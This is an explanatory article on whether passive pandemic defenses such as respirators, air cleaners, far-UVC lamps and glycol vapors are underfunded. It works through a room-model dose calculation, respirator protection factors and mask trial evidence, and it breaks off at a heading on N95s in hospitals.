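# Air purifiers, respirators and other passive defenses against catastrophic pandemics: are they underfunded?

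## What are passive defenses, and what kind of pandemic are they for?

Passive defenses are physical barriers that keep germs out of human bodies. They include respirators (close-fitting masks that filter inhaled air), air filters, germicidal ultraviolet lamps and disinfectant vapors. A filter catches a particle whether it carries influenza, measles or a previously unknown virus, so people can use it before anyone knows what is spreading. Biosecurity researchers call such tools pathogen-agnostic.

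*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study from the research organization RAND (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "physical defenses" for material protections other than medicines. The main alternative is medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, most of which target a particular pathogen. Patel and colleagues note that medicines dominate existing biodefense efforts. Some researchers and philanthropists think this balance is badly wrong, at least for the most severe pandemics.

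### How severe a pandemic

The danger in question is global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event so severe that governments and societies could not contain the damage. This is close to a definition by Schoch-Spana and colleagues, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, of a disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) instead define the risk by its outcome, as events that could damage civilization badly enough to threaten its long-term survival.

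In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, written for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Gregory Lewis suggests that a biological event starts to threaten civilization when it kills roughly a tenth of humanity. The Black Death was near that threshold. The 1918 influenza was below it, killing 2.5 to 5 percent of the world's people, and COVID-19 was far below it, with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 according to *For the Good of the Globe*. Lewis also excludes antibiotic resistance, even on a projection of 100 million deaths over 35 years, because humanity survived without antibiotics for most of its past.

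Infection might cause only some of the deaths. *No Place to Hide* describes a cascade in which hospitals fail, essential workers fall ill or die, supply chains break and famine follows, so that the collapse kills far more people than the disease. Planners therefore pay close attention to vital workers, the people who must leave home to keep power, water, food and health care going.

Lewis thinks, with considerable uncertainty, that the danger from natural pandemics of this size has declined, while biotechnology has made accidents and deliberate misuse more worrying. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grantmaking at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, goes further in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, attributing more than 99 percent of the biological risk of human extinction to technology. He gives natural outbreaks a larger share of the risk of smaller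 catastrophes. Both views are judgments, since the modern world has never been through such an event. Any evidence about how equipment would perform in one must also come from milder diseases, laboratory tests and models.

### Why medicines may come late, and why air matters most

The main argument against relying on medicines is that they may arrive too late. A stockpile of vaccines and drugs for known diseases will probably do little against a new pathogen, and less against one engineered to evade it. Developers would have to design, test and mass-produce a new product while the outbreak grew. The 2022 US biodefense strategy aims for a candidate vaccine within 100 days and enough doses for the whole population 30 days after approval. Patel and colleagues call this ambitious and point out that many pathogens have gone decades without an effective vaccine.

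This argument rests on a forecast of how fast drug makers and regulators can move, and the forecast could be wrong. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a forum post whose author worked on ultraviolet disinfection and favors physical defenses, concedes that no law of physics stops people from developing and deploying a vaccine within a day. Vaccines against whole families of viruses might also help in many scenarios.

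*The Four Pillars* (Snyder-Beattie, 2025) compares the routes by which a pathogen can enter a person and concludes that breathing is the hardest to block, which is a reason to concentrate on air. The lungs have a large surface, and nobody can stop using them for long. Patel and colleagues put the limits at about three minutes without air, three days without water and at least three weeks without food. People can boil water, cook food, store both in sealed containers before an outbreak arrives and wipe surfaces with cheap disinfectant, but storing a month's supply of air is impractical.

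Experience in wealthy countries supports this ranking. Public health measures there have eliminated or greatly reduced waterborne disease, while respiratory infections still cause pandemics. HIV is an exception, since it reached rich countries through sex and blood, but people have more ways to avoid a virus that needs such contact than one that spreads through the air. The ranking may also differ where water is still unsafe.

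Masks and filters would not protect crops. Snyder-Beattie considers this gap small because, in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, he assigns more than 95 percent of the gravest biological risk to pathogens that infect humans and less than 5 percent to attacks on agriculture. Anyone who put the agricultural share much higher would have less reason to favor them.

### Installed defenses and worn ones

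In the strict sense, a defense is passive if it keeps working after installation with little further attention. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* uses the word this way for air filtration and far-UVC, which is ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers that inactivates microbes and penetrates skin and eyes far less than light from conventional germicidal lamps. It favors these defenses on the grounds that people are lazy and make mistakes, so they can't be relied on to put on protective equipment and wear it properly. The wide sense of "passive" also includes respirators, which are just as pathogen-agnostic but work only when someone wears them.

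The difference affects when protection begins. A far-UVC lamp in a classroom ceiling acts on the breath of the first infected pupil, and enough such lamps could in theory end an outbreak before anyone detected it. A respirator in a cupboard protects no one until its owner learns of the outbreak and chooses to wear it. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be willing if infection means certain death. That is plausible once a disease is visibly killing people, but much less so in the first weeks, before the deaths are noticed.

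Respirators have the practical advantage that a government can buy them in bulk and store them in a warehouse. Lamps and filters must already be running in many buildings to work against the first case. An air cleaner in a warehouse is not strictly passive either, because it is emergency stock that somebody has to deliver and plug in.

### Three scenarios

Patel and colleagues work with three imagined pandemics, in each of which people breathe in the pathogen.

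- In the fast scenario, a new pathogen spreads through the air from person to person, partly through people who do not yet feel ill. Doctors recognize the threat right after the first death, but the disease moves faster than vaccine makers can, and faster than existing protective equipment can contain it.
- In the silent scenario, the pathogen spreads in the same way but causes no visible symptoms for months or years. Much of the population could carry it before anyone thought to look.
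- In the saturating scenario, the pathogen multiplies in the environment and builds up in outdoor air and water and on surfaces, so that keeping away from other people no longer protects anyone. One possible cause is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which many immune systems might fail to recognize.

Patel and colleagues deliberately model an extreme pathogen. They assume that it kills everyone it infects, a rate that untreated rabies and pneumonic plague approach, and they are not confident that nature or engineering could combine all the traits they specify. Like engineers building in a safety margin, they reason that equipment that copes with the extreme case should also cope with milder ones. But they also assume, optimistically, that governments act at once, the public complies fully and no vital worker stays home out of fear, so a real society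 would probably need more protection than their figures imply.

The equipment needed also differs by scenario. Respirators and air cleaners fit the fast pandemic best. In the silent pandemic, hardly anyone would be wearing a mask. Patel and colleagues doubt that clean indoor air alone could be relied on in the worst cases, because people taking no other precautions would keep infecting one another at close range, so they put an early-warning system first. With a saturating pathogen, the threat comes from outdoors, and the defenses considered in the study are filtered shelters and fully enclosed suits.

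### From a blog post to a funding program

Carl Shulman set out the idea in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (October 2020). He extrapolated from genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilization and robotics to a world that could contain any new pandemic immediately. The measures would work against any pathogen and could be put in place beforehand, and he saw few dual-use problems (ways the same technology could be used for harm). If such a world is attainable, he argued, humanity should think of the risk of biological catastrophe as temporary.

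Snyder-Beattie recalls in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* that the idea at that point was to make whole cities as secure as the highest-containment laboratories. This seemed affordable only after advanced AI had made the world enormously richer.

In 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley called for "super PPE" (personal protective equipment), better sterilization, refuges that keep some people permanently in quarantine, a center for early detection, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. They criticized the protective equipment then on sale because ordinary masks and suits took training to fit and were meant for routine use, while gear for extreme conditions was bulky and scarce. They wanted a suit in which people with severe immune deficiencies could lead fairly normal lives, at a price that would persuade the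 US government to buy 100 million. They included medical countermeasures but were not ready to recommend them as a general area for large projects, partly because some of that work could also speed up the engineering of viruses.

The 2025 plans require much less invention. *The Four Pillars* combines protective equipment, hardened buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. For protective equipment, it favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters and are already on the market. After running more numbers, Snyder-Beattie came to think that existing respirators and good air filtration could protect a household from something like mirror bacteria. He had previously thought that survival might require spacesuits and airlocks.

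Funders and advocates have begun to support these defenses. Coefficient Giving made "transmission suppression" one of four categories in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, with stockpiles of protective equipment, air filters and disinfectant vapors as examples. It expected its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million in grants that year across all the team's work. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two-to-three-year campaign to persuade one government to stockpile enough high-quality respirators to last its critical workers through a six-month worst-case pandemic.

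These documents come from a small circle of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. Snyder-Beattie credits Shulman with similar earlier ideas, and credits Adin Richards and Damon Binder with much of the research behind *The Four Pillars*. Patel and colleagues thank Richards and Binder for their feedback. Gifts from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped pay for the RAND study, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

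### The thesis and its parts

Snyder-Beattie makes the boldest claim, writing in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* that simple, cheap countermeasures such as protective equipment, air filters and ultraviolet light could, if deployed everywhere, solve "the vast majority of existential biological risk". Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. A 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours introduces his team's plan a little more modestly, as one that could cut the worst risks by at least half. On funding, *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a US policy memo, objects to constraints that tie some of the federal countermeasure program's resources mainly to pharmaceuticals.

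At full strength, then, the thesis is that governments pay heavily for products that would arrive too late in the worst pandemic, and neglect inexpensive equipment that would work from the first day against any pathogen, reduce ordinary illness in the meantime and give an attacker nothing new. That bundles together five claims:

- The tools work. They prevent infections in real buildings, and enough of them could keep a society running while a lethal pathogen spreads.
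- They bring everyday benefits, such as fewer colds and less particle pollution, which might lead people to buy them without any thought of catastrophe.
- They are hard to misuse, because a better filter does not help anyone to make a worse pathogen.
- They are underfunded, given the harm they could prevent.
- They are good value, in that another dollar spent on them does more than the same dollar spent on vaccines, surveillance or prevention.

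A reader can accept some of these and reject others, and no single tool has all the virtues on the list. Any reduction in colds would have to come from lamps and filters that run every day, whereas the cheap emergency stockpile consists mostly of respirators, which prevent no colds while in storage. A small budget may reflect neglect or a sound judgment that the returns are low. Supporters disagree about how much funding should shift. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* says that a "czar of biosecurity resources" who agreed with it would shift funds only slightly toward broad defenses. A commenter was surprised, because spending on vaccines and other medical countermeasures looked so much larger than spending on all passive measures combined.

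## How do respirators and air cleaners reduce the chance of infection?

An infected person releases droplets with every breath, and many more when talking or coughing. Large droplets soon fall to the floor, but small ones float through the room and can carry pathogens into someone else's lungs. The virus that causes COVID-19 travels mainly in particles between about 0.1 and 10 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) across, as Yang, Myers and colleagues note in *Evaluating source control efficacy against exhaled submicron particles* (2024).

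Physical defenses can interrupt airborne transmission at several points. A mask on the infected person captures some droplets before they reach the room, which researchers call source control. Ventilation, filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapors remove or inactivate pathogens in the air. A respirator on the other person catches much of what remains before that person inhales it.

### The room model

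Patel and colleagues combine all of these steps in one equation, adapted from the Wells-Riley model, a standard way to estimate the risk of airborne infection indoors. They assume that the air is well mixed, so everyone in the room breathes the same concentration of pathogens. The number of airborne pathogens, n, then changes at the rate

dn/dt = N r / Pₒ − λ n

Here N is the number of infectious people, r is the number of live pathogens each of them sheds per hour, and Pₒ is the outward protection factor of their masks. A mask with an outward factor of 10 lets a tenth of the pathogens out. The removal rate, λ, is the sum of the rates at which ventilation, settling, the natural death of the pathogen and deliberate cleaning remove live pathogens from the air.

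Removal is proportional to n, so it speeds up as pathogens accumulate. The level rises until removal balances shedding, at which point dn/dt is zero and n = N r / (Pₒ λ). Dividing by the room's volume, V, gives the concentration. Someone who breathes b cubic meters of air per hour for t hours, in a respirator with an inward protection factor of Pᵢ, therefore inhales a dose of

D = N r b t / (V λ Pᵢ Pₒ)

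The dose is proportional to shedding, breathing rate and time, and inversely proportional to room volume, removal rate and both protection factors. Because the defenses multiply, modest ones combined can do as much as one very good one. For example, halving what people exhale, what stays in the air and what others inhale cuts the dose to an eighth.

Suppose one infected person sheds 200 live pathogens per hour into a classroom of 200 cubic meters, where the removal rate is 1 per hour. The number in the air settles at 200, or one per cubic meter. Another person who breathes 1 cubic meter per hour, the rate Patel and colleagues use for light activity, then inhales two pathogens in two hours.

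The usual Wells-Riley model then turns the dose into a probability of infection, 1 − e^(−D), with D measured in "quanta". One quantum is the amount that would infect 63 percent of the people who inhaled it. Patel and colleagues skip this step and require the dose to stay below one infectious dose, which they set at a single live pathogen. If people inhale one pathogen on average, 63 percent of them will still inhale at least one, since some inhale none and others several. Reducing this risk to 10 percent would take almost ten times as much protection.

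The model also underestimates the risk from close contact. Two people talking face to face breathe each other's exhaled air before it has mixed with the rest of the room's air. A filter in the corner therefore does little to protect them, but a respirator still works at that distance.

### What an air change does

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. One air change brings in a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room. The clean air mixes with the old and some of it leaves again, so one air change clears only 63 percent of the original pathogens, two clear 86 percent and three clear 95 percent. In general, n air changes clear a share of 1 − e^(−n). Filters and lamps bring in no outside air, so their effect is measured in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the number of air changes per hour that would clear pathogens at the same rate.

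Those percentages apply after the infected person has left the room. While that person is still there and shedding, the dose in the room model is inversely proportional to the removal rate, so raising removal from 1 to 3.5 air changes per hour cuts the dose 3.5-fold. Patel and colleagues recommend this increase of 2.5 eACH for vital workplaces, alongside respirators.

In the classroom example, the dose falls from 2 pathogens to 0.57. If each pathogen counts as one quantum, the chance of infection falls from 86 to 44 percent, so a 3.5-fold cut in dose only halves the risk. At low doses, risk falls almost in proportion to dose. With an initial dose of 0.1 quanta, the same cut would lower the risk from 9.5 to 2.8 percent. Air cleaning therefore prevents a larger share of infections where exposure is already light, and it can do little against a very contagious disease.

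Pathogens take time to build up in a room that starts with clean air, so the first hour is safer than the steady state implies. Solving the equation shows that going from 1 to 3.5 air changes per hour cuts the dose only 1.8-fold over a one-hour meeting, but 3.2-fold over an eight-hour working day.

### Masks and respirators compared

The filter in a respirator is a mat of fine fibers that can catch particles smaller than the gaps between the fibers. Larger particles are too heavy to follow the air as it bends around a fiber, so they hit it. The smallest particles jitter and drift into fibers. Many filters also carry an electric charge that attracts particles. Particles of intermediate size are the hardest to catch. For charged filters, these are mostly from 30 to 100 nanometers, according to *Comparison of Simulated Workplace Protection Factors* (He, Vo and colleagues, 2015). The US National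 Institute for Occupational Safety and Health certifies filters by testing them with particles that are difficult to catch. An N95 filter must stop at least 95 percent of these particles, and a P100 filter at least 99.97 percent.

Air also leaks in around the edges of a respirator. The share of particles that reaches the wearer is roughly the share that passes through the filter plus the share that leaks past the seal. If 1 percent comes through the filter and 4 percent around it, the wearer breathes in about 5 percent of the particles, a protection factor of 20. A perfect filter would raise that only to 25, because the 4 percent leak would remain.

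The table compares the main types. The measured figures are approximate averages from Patel and colleagues for people simulating work in a laboratory, except the figure for the surgical mask, which their comparison did not include. The assigned factors are the values that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tells employers to rely on, listed in its *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009).

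| Type | Assigned factor | Measured average | Exhaled air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | None | Usually below 10 | Partly filtered, leaks at the edges |
| Disposable N95 | 10 | 100–1,000 | Filtered, unless the model has a valve |
| Elastomeric half mask | 10 | 100–1,000 | Unfiltered on most models |
| Elastomeric full facepiece | 50 | 1,000–10,000 | Usually unfiltered |
| Powered, loose-fitting | 25 | 100–1,000 | Usually unfiltered |
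| Powered, with hood or helmet | 25, or 1,000 if the maker proves it | 10,000–100,000 | Usually unfiltered |

Surgical masks protect least because they fit loosely. *Particle Size-Selective Assessment of Protection of European Standard FFP Respirators* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2016) found that disposable respirators gave 11.5 to 15.9 times as much protection on average.

A powered respirator uses a fan to blow filtered air into the hood or facepiece. The constant outward flow keeps particles out, so loose-fitting models don't need a tight seal and can be worn with a beard. But powered respirators are noisy, cost more than unpowered ones and need charged batteries.

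Wearers of elastomeric respirators can test the seal by covering the filters and trying to inhale. These masks can also last for months of use, whereas disposable respirators lose their fit with reuse. *Incidence of Fit Test Failure During N95 Respirator Reuse and Extended Use*, a study of emergency department staff, calls the failure rates of reused N95s "unacceptably high", although the taste-based test it used often fails masks that fit. But elastomeric respirators muffle speech, collect moisture and need cleaning.

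A respirator's filter can matter more than whether the respirator is elastomeric (rubber) or disposable. In a laboratory study, He and colleagues measured eight models on 25 people who had passed a fit test. Against particles of 10 to 100 nanometers, the two disposable N95s averaged protection factors of 110 and 114, and the two elastomeric respirators with N95 filters averaged 108 and 358. With P100 filters, the elastomerics averaged over 11,000. Disposable P100 respirators averaged 4,571 and 9,420. The researchers caution that laboratory tests may overestimate protection in workplaces, where people work harder and move more.

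### Why regulators assign a factor of 10

Half masks often reach protection factors of 100 or more, but OSHA assigns them a factor of 10. It wants a figure that nearly every properly trained and fitted worker will exceed, rather than an average, which describes the typical wearer.

OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors* (2006) pooled 1,339 measurements taken inside and outside half masks while people worked in places such as foundries and battery plants. A mask's protection factor is the concentration of a contaminant outside it divided by the concentration inside. Only 4.5 percent of the readings for elastomerics and 1.6 percent of those for disposables fell below a factor of 10, and regulators have traditionally accepted up to 5 percent. The data would have supported precise factors of 12 for elastomerics and 18.1 for disposables, and OSHA says the 10 it assigned understates the true protection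 of both. In one battery plant, an elastomeric half mask averaged a protection factor of 562 with one type of filter and 1,006 with another. Those workers were clean-shaven and had passed a fit test, and researchers watched them individually.

Fit tests add a further margin. An instrument counts particles inside and outside the mask while a worker wears it, and the ratio of outside to inside is the fit factor. To pass, the fit factor must be at least ten times the assigned protection factor, or at least 100 for a half mask, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Respirator Fit Testing, Assigned Protection Factors and Maximum Use Concentrations* (2021) explains. The same half mask can therefore be described as "rated at 10" or as having "a fit factor above 100".

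Most people would not get a fit test in an emergency. In *N95 filtering facepiece respirator fit assessment outcomes*, Bagheri Hosseinabadi, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave one N95 model to 384 visitors at the Minnesota State Fair. Staff showed them how to put it on but gave no formal training. While reading aloud for a minute, 50 percent of women reached a fit factor of 100, as did 37 percent of men without facial hair and 16 percent of men with it, but nobody with a full beard. A fit factor of 50 still keeps out 98 percent of particles, but about half of the men with full beards scored below 25.

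Teaching people to wear respirators may help somewhat. *A study on the effectiveness of N95 mask-wearing training through fit tests* (Hong and Lee, 2025) found that 45.5 percent of Korean hospital workers with earlier mask education passed a fit test, compared with 32.9 percent of those without it. Screening out bad fits seems to help more. In an experiment by Coffey and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, the leakiest 5 percent of cases let in at least 33 percent of particles. Excluding people who failed a fit test reduced that figure to 4 percent.

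A few poor fits can greatly raise a workforce's average dose, because the dose each worker inhales is proportional to the inverse of their protection factor. If one worker has a factor of 1,000 and another has 10, their average factor is 505, but together they inhale about 5 percent of the particles around them, the same as two people with factors of 20. A planner worried about total infections should therefore look at the worst fits first. Patel and colleagues base their plan on a protection factor of 200, the geometric mean of measurements by He and colleagues. The geometric mean gives less weight to very high readings than an ordinary average does, but using it still understates the average dose.

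### Filtering the air that people breathe out

Most elastomeric respirators have an exhalation valve, a flap that closes when the wearer inhales and opens when they exhale. It makes breathing easier and lets out moisture and carbon dioxide. The valve does not reduce the wearer's protection, but it lets exhaled breath out unfiltered, as Fernando, Peterson and Portnoff (2021) explain in *Advancements in Elastomeric Respirator Technology for Use as Source Control*.

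Exhalation valves greatly reduce source control, which is a mask's ability to keep an infected wearer's particles out of the air. Yang and colleagues fitted masks to an artificial head with a breathing machine and measured how many particles of 20 to 210 nanometers escaped. Valved elastomerics let out up to about 90 percent, and covering the valve with a surgical mask reduced this only to about 70 percent. Valved N95s let out around 50 percent, surgical masks up to about 40 percent, and N95s without valves about 10 percent. In the room model, a valved elastomeric on an infected person therefore has an outward factor close to 1, meaning it blocks almost none of the particles they exhale and is worse than a surgical mask.

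Masks perform better against larger particles. *A comparison of performance metrics for cloth face masks* reports tests using simulated coughs and breaths with particles typically about 1.3 micrometers across. N95s and a surgical mask captured 83 to 99 percent of the aerosol, and most cloth and procedure masks captured 35 to 71 percent.

Masks look less effective when measured on patients. In *Infectious Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) in Exhaled Aerosols*, 49 people with COVID-19 spoke and sang into a collecting device with and without cloth or surgical masks. The masks cut viral genetic material by 77 percent in coarse droplets but 48 percent in fine ones (margin of error 3 to 72 percent). In the room model, those cuts correspond to outward factors of about 4 and 2. The researchers also grew live virus from two fine-droplet samples from masked patients.

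Manufacturers have begun to fix the problem of valves that release unfiltered breath. Fernando and colleagues describe the MSA Advantage 290, the first elastomeric half mask without an exhalation valve that US regulators approved, and a 3M accessory that filters the air leaving a mask's valve. Owners can block the valve on some older models so that breath goes back out through the main filters. This increases breathing resistance and carbon dioxide inside the mask, though the models that US government researchers modified still met the official limit for resistance. For disposable respirators, *Filtering Facepiece Respirators with an Exhalation Valve* (Portnoff, Schall and colleagues, 2020) found that covering the inside of the valve with surgical tape gave source control similar to that of a model without a valve.

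How well a valveless elastomeric respirator filters outgoing air matters for the most ambitious plans. Patel and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that it works equally well in both directions, with a factor of 200 each way, which gives two wearers a combined protection of 40,000. Outward protection may be lower, because exhaling pushes a mask away from the face while inhaling pulls it in. If the outward factor were only 10, about what Yang and colleagues measured for disposable N95s, the combined protection would be 2,000, and the air in the room would have to be 20 times cleaner to make up the difference.

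### Ventilation and filtration

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. US standards for offices amount to roughly 1 to 2 air changes per hour, and many buildings fall short of them. Opening windows can greatly increase ventilation in mild weather, at no cost and with no equipment.

In winter or a hot summer, the energy bill becomes the main obstacle to bringing in more outdoor air. Adding 2.5 air changes per hour to the 200-cubic-meter classroom requires another 500 cubic meters of outdoor air every hour. Heating that much air by 20 degrees Celsius takes about 3.4 kilowatts, unless the building recovers heat from the air it expels. A portable filter can supply the same amount of clean air with a fan that draws perhaps 50 to 100 watts.

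The amount of clean air a filter supplies is its airflow multiplied by the share of particles it catches. A HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filter catches at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across in one pass, but a coarser filter can clean a room just as quickly if more air flows through it. Makeshift devices can therefore work well. Patel and colleagues cite tests by Dal Porto and colleagues in which a box fan with filters attached delivered about 1,200 cubic meters of clean air per hour, which would be 6 eACH in the classroom. With enough units, filtration can reasonably supply the 8 to 12 eACH found in some hospital rooms, but going higher takes an awkward number of machines.

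People usually complain about the noise of portable air cleaners. A teacher who turns a loud one down to its lowest setting reduces the protection it provides, so a portable filter is a passive defense only if people can tolerate its sound. Buying a larger unit and running it slowly helps. Filters raise few safety questions apart from the need to replace them, and they remove smoke and dust as well as pathogens.

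Filters can also go into a building's central ventilation system. *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends filters rated MERV-13 or better where the system can handle them, and tells owners to check that air is not leaking around the filter's edges. Filters clean the air only as fast as the central fans circulate it, so upgrading the filter achieves little in a system that runs for a few minutes each hour.

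### Ultraviolet light

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at about 254 nanometers, which damages the genetic material of microbes but can also cause painful burns to people's eyes and skin. Upper-room systems avoid this by shining the light across the top of the room, above people's heads. Natural air currents or a fan carry pathogens up into the light and bring disinfected air back down.

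A good upper-room installation can exceed 20 eACH. It uses less energy than heating the equivalent amount of outdoor air, and the lamps are silent. But it needs a high enough ceiling and careful aiming to keep the light away from people. The room's air also has to circulate, or the lamps will keep treating the same air near the ceiling while pathogens build up below. The CDC recommends upper-room systems as an extra layer, especially for large gatherings, and advises owners to consult professionals. Lamps can also be installed inside air ducts.

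Unlike upper-room lamps, far-UVC lamps can shine directly into the occupied part of a room, so they can act on the air between two people in conversation. Proteins absorb the lamps' 222-nanometer light so strongly that little of it gets through the dead outer layer of skin or the film of tears on the eye, but viruses and bacteria are small enough for the light to reach their insides.

In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022), bacteria were continuously released into a chamber with 3 air changes per hour. Five lamps reduced the steady level of live bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to another 184 air changes per hour. This matches the room model, in which raising the removal rate from 3 to 187 per hour leaves 1.6 percent of the original level. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus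 in an occupied room* (Buonanno et al., 2024) describes a test closer to everyday conditions. Four lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages reduced live airborne mouse norovirus by 99.8 percent, though uncertain airflow made that estimate less precise.

Lamps in an ordinary office are unlikely to achieve 184 eACH. The result depends on how sensitive the pathogen is to the light, how many lamps there are for the size of the room and whether furniture blocks the light. Both experiments kept exposure within recommended limits, but few building owners would install lamps so densely.

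The lamps need an optical filter to block longer, more harmful wavelengths. Researchers have found no acute skin or eye damage from filtered lamps at permitted doses. Nobody has followed people through decades of daily exposure, which is an important gap because the lamps are meant to shine on schoolchildren all day.

Ozone is a more immediate concern. Light at 222 nanometers splits some oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone also reacts with substances such as cleaning products and fragrances to form other pollutants, including fine particles. Some researchers had thought the amount of ozone was negligible until Peng and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Significant Production of Ozone from Germicidal UV Lights at 222 nm*.

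Ozone, like an airborne pathogen, builds up until it is removed as fast as it is produced. A lamp therefore raises ozone most in a poorly ventilated room, where disinfection is also most useful. Using fewer lamps, adding ventilation or running an air cleaner with activated carbon would lower the ozone level. Far-UVC that provides 20 eACH might produce an acceptable amount of ozone in a room where far-UVC that provides 184 eACH would produce too much.

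### Glycols and other vapors

Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol vapors can disinfect air. Patel and colleagues describe their effect on microbes as biophysical, unlike that of oxidants such as hydrogen peroxide and hypochlorous acid, which attack microbes chemically. They cite a 2023 paper by Styles and colleagues, *Propylene Glycol Inactivates Respiratory Viruses and Prevents Airborne Transmission*.

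Glycols have no typical eACH that can be quoted with confidence, because the rate depends on the pathogen and on the concentration of vapor, which someone has to maintain as ventilation carries it away. A simple vaporizer uses little electricity, makes little noise and could treat a large space at short notice, but glycols don't remove smoke or dust.

Patel and colleagues suggest that people could use glycols and low concentrations of the oxidants in occupied rooms during a crisis "without posing an immediate severe health threat". That standard suits an emergency but is too low for a school or office in normal times, where people would breathe the vapor every day for years. A sealed machine could treat air with harsher chemicals, such as concentrated ozone, but it would have to remove them reliably before releasing the air. The CDC advises caution with emerging air-cleaning technologies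 in general.

### A good respirator worn most of the time

A respirator with a protection factor of 100 reduces the dose 100-fold for someone who wears it the whole time they are in contaminated air. If they wear it for only 90 percent of that time, the dose falls only about 9-fold, because the time without it contributes 0.10 of the original dose and the time with it contributes another 0.009 (0.90 divided by 100). OSHA calls a protection factor that includes the time when the respirator is off an "effective protection factor."

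Nearly all of the remaining dose comes from the unmasked time, so a better respirator barely reduces it. A respirator with a protection factor of 1,000, worn 90 percent of the time, reduces the dose 9.9-fold. Wearing the factor-100 respirator 99 percent of the time would reduce it 50-fold.

Cleaning the air reduces the dose even when people aren't wearing the respirator. Raising the removal rate from 1 to 3.5 air changes per hour reduces the dose 3.5-fold, and combining this with wearing the respirator 90 percent of the time reduces it 32-fold. If people wear the respirator less than about 72 percent of the time, air cleaning alone reduces the dose more than the respirator alone.

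The calculation treats every minute as equally dangerous. But people take masks off to eat, drink and talk, often close to others who are also unmasked, so the 10 percent of the time they spend unmasked could easily account for more than 10 percent of their exposure. Patel and colleagues assume that vital workers never unmask indoors at work, and that they eat, drink and sleep outdoors or at home. A workplace that could not enforce these rules would need cleaner air in its canteen than on its factory floor.

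## What have trials in real buildings and communities found?

Laboratory tests show that respirators, filters and ultraviolet lamps reduce the pathogens people inhale, but not how many infections this prevents among people who share meals, go home to their families and take their masks off to talk. To measure that, researchers compare groups with and without the equipment, ideally assigning it at random so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

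Most trials report a ratio. A ratio of 0.90 means the group with the equipment had 10 percent fewer infections than the comparison group. The range in parentheses is the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the set of true effects that fit the data. If the range includes 1, the data are consistent with the equipment having no effect. Headline writers often report such a result as "no effect", even when the range also includes a large benefit.

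### Masks in public

The largest mask trial, described in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022), took place in rural Bangladesh between November 2020 and April 2021. Researchers randomized 600 villages with about 342,000 adults. In half of the villages, staff gave out free masks, explained why they mattered and reminded people to wear them. Observers saw 42 percent of people in these villages wearing masks properly, compared with 13 percent in the others.

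COVID-19 cases, counted as people who both reported symptoms and had antibodies to the virus, were 9.5 percent less common in the villages with free masks (ratio 0.91, 0.82–1.00). The reduction was slightly larger in villages given surgical masks, and cloth masks had no clear effect. Dividing the 9.5 percent by the 29-point rise in mask wearing suggests that going from no masks to universal masks would prevent about a third of cases. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every extra wearer adds the same benefit and that masks caused the whole difference, although people in the villages with free masks also kept farther apart.

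Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) doubt even the modest result. In *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial in Bangladesh*, they point out that the case counts were almost equal, with 1,086 in the villages given free masks and 1,106 in the others. The rate was lower in the mask villages mainly because staff, who knew which villages were getting masks, had enrolled more people there. If the extra people were less likely to fall ill or to report it, the difference in enrollment could explain some or all of the apparent benefit.

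Two Scandinavian trials randomized individuals. In Norway, Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,647 adults for *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* and asked half of them to wear a surgical mask around others in public for two weeks. In the mask group, 8.9 percent reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2 percent of the control group (odds ratio 0.71, 0.58–0.87). An odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks when the outcome is uncommon. The result is statistically clear, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so those who wore masks may have been less inclined to report mild symptoms. The researchers found no clear effect on COVID-19.

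In a Danish trial, Bundgaard and colleagues (2021) asked about half of the participants to wear surgical masks outside the home for a month in spring 2020, and 4,862 people finished. Infections were identified by home antibody tests, laboratory tests and hospital diagnoses. Infection rates were 1.8 percent in the mask group and 2.1 percent in the other group (odds ratio 0.82, 0.54–1.23), consistent with anything from a 46 percent reduction to a 23 percent increase in the odds. Fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn masks as instructed.

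Both Scandinavian trials measured only how well a mask protects its wearer. Most other people in the shops and buses were unmasked, so the trials could not measure any benefit from source control, meaning masks reducing spread from infected wearers. The Bangladeshi trial could measure that benefit because whole villages took part.

### N95s in hospitals

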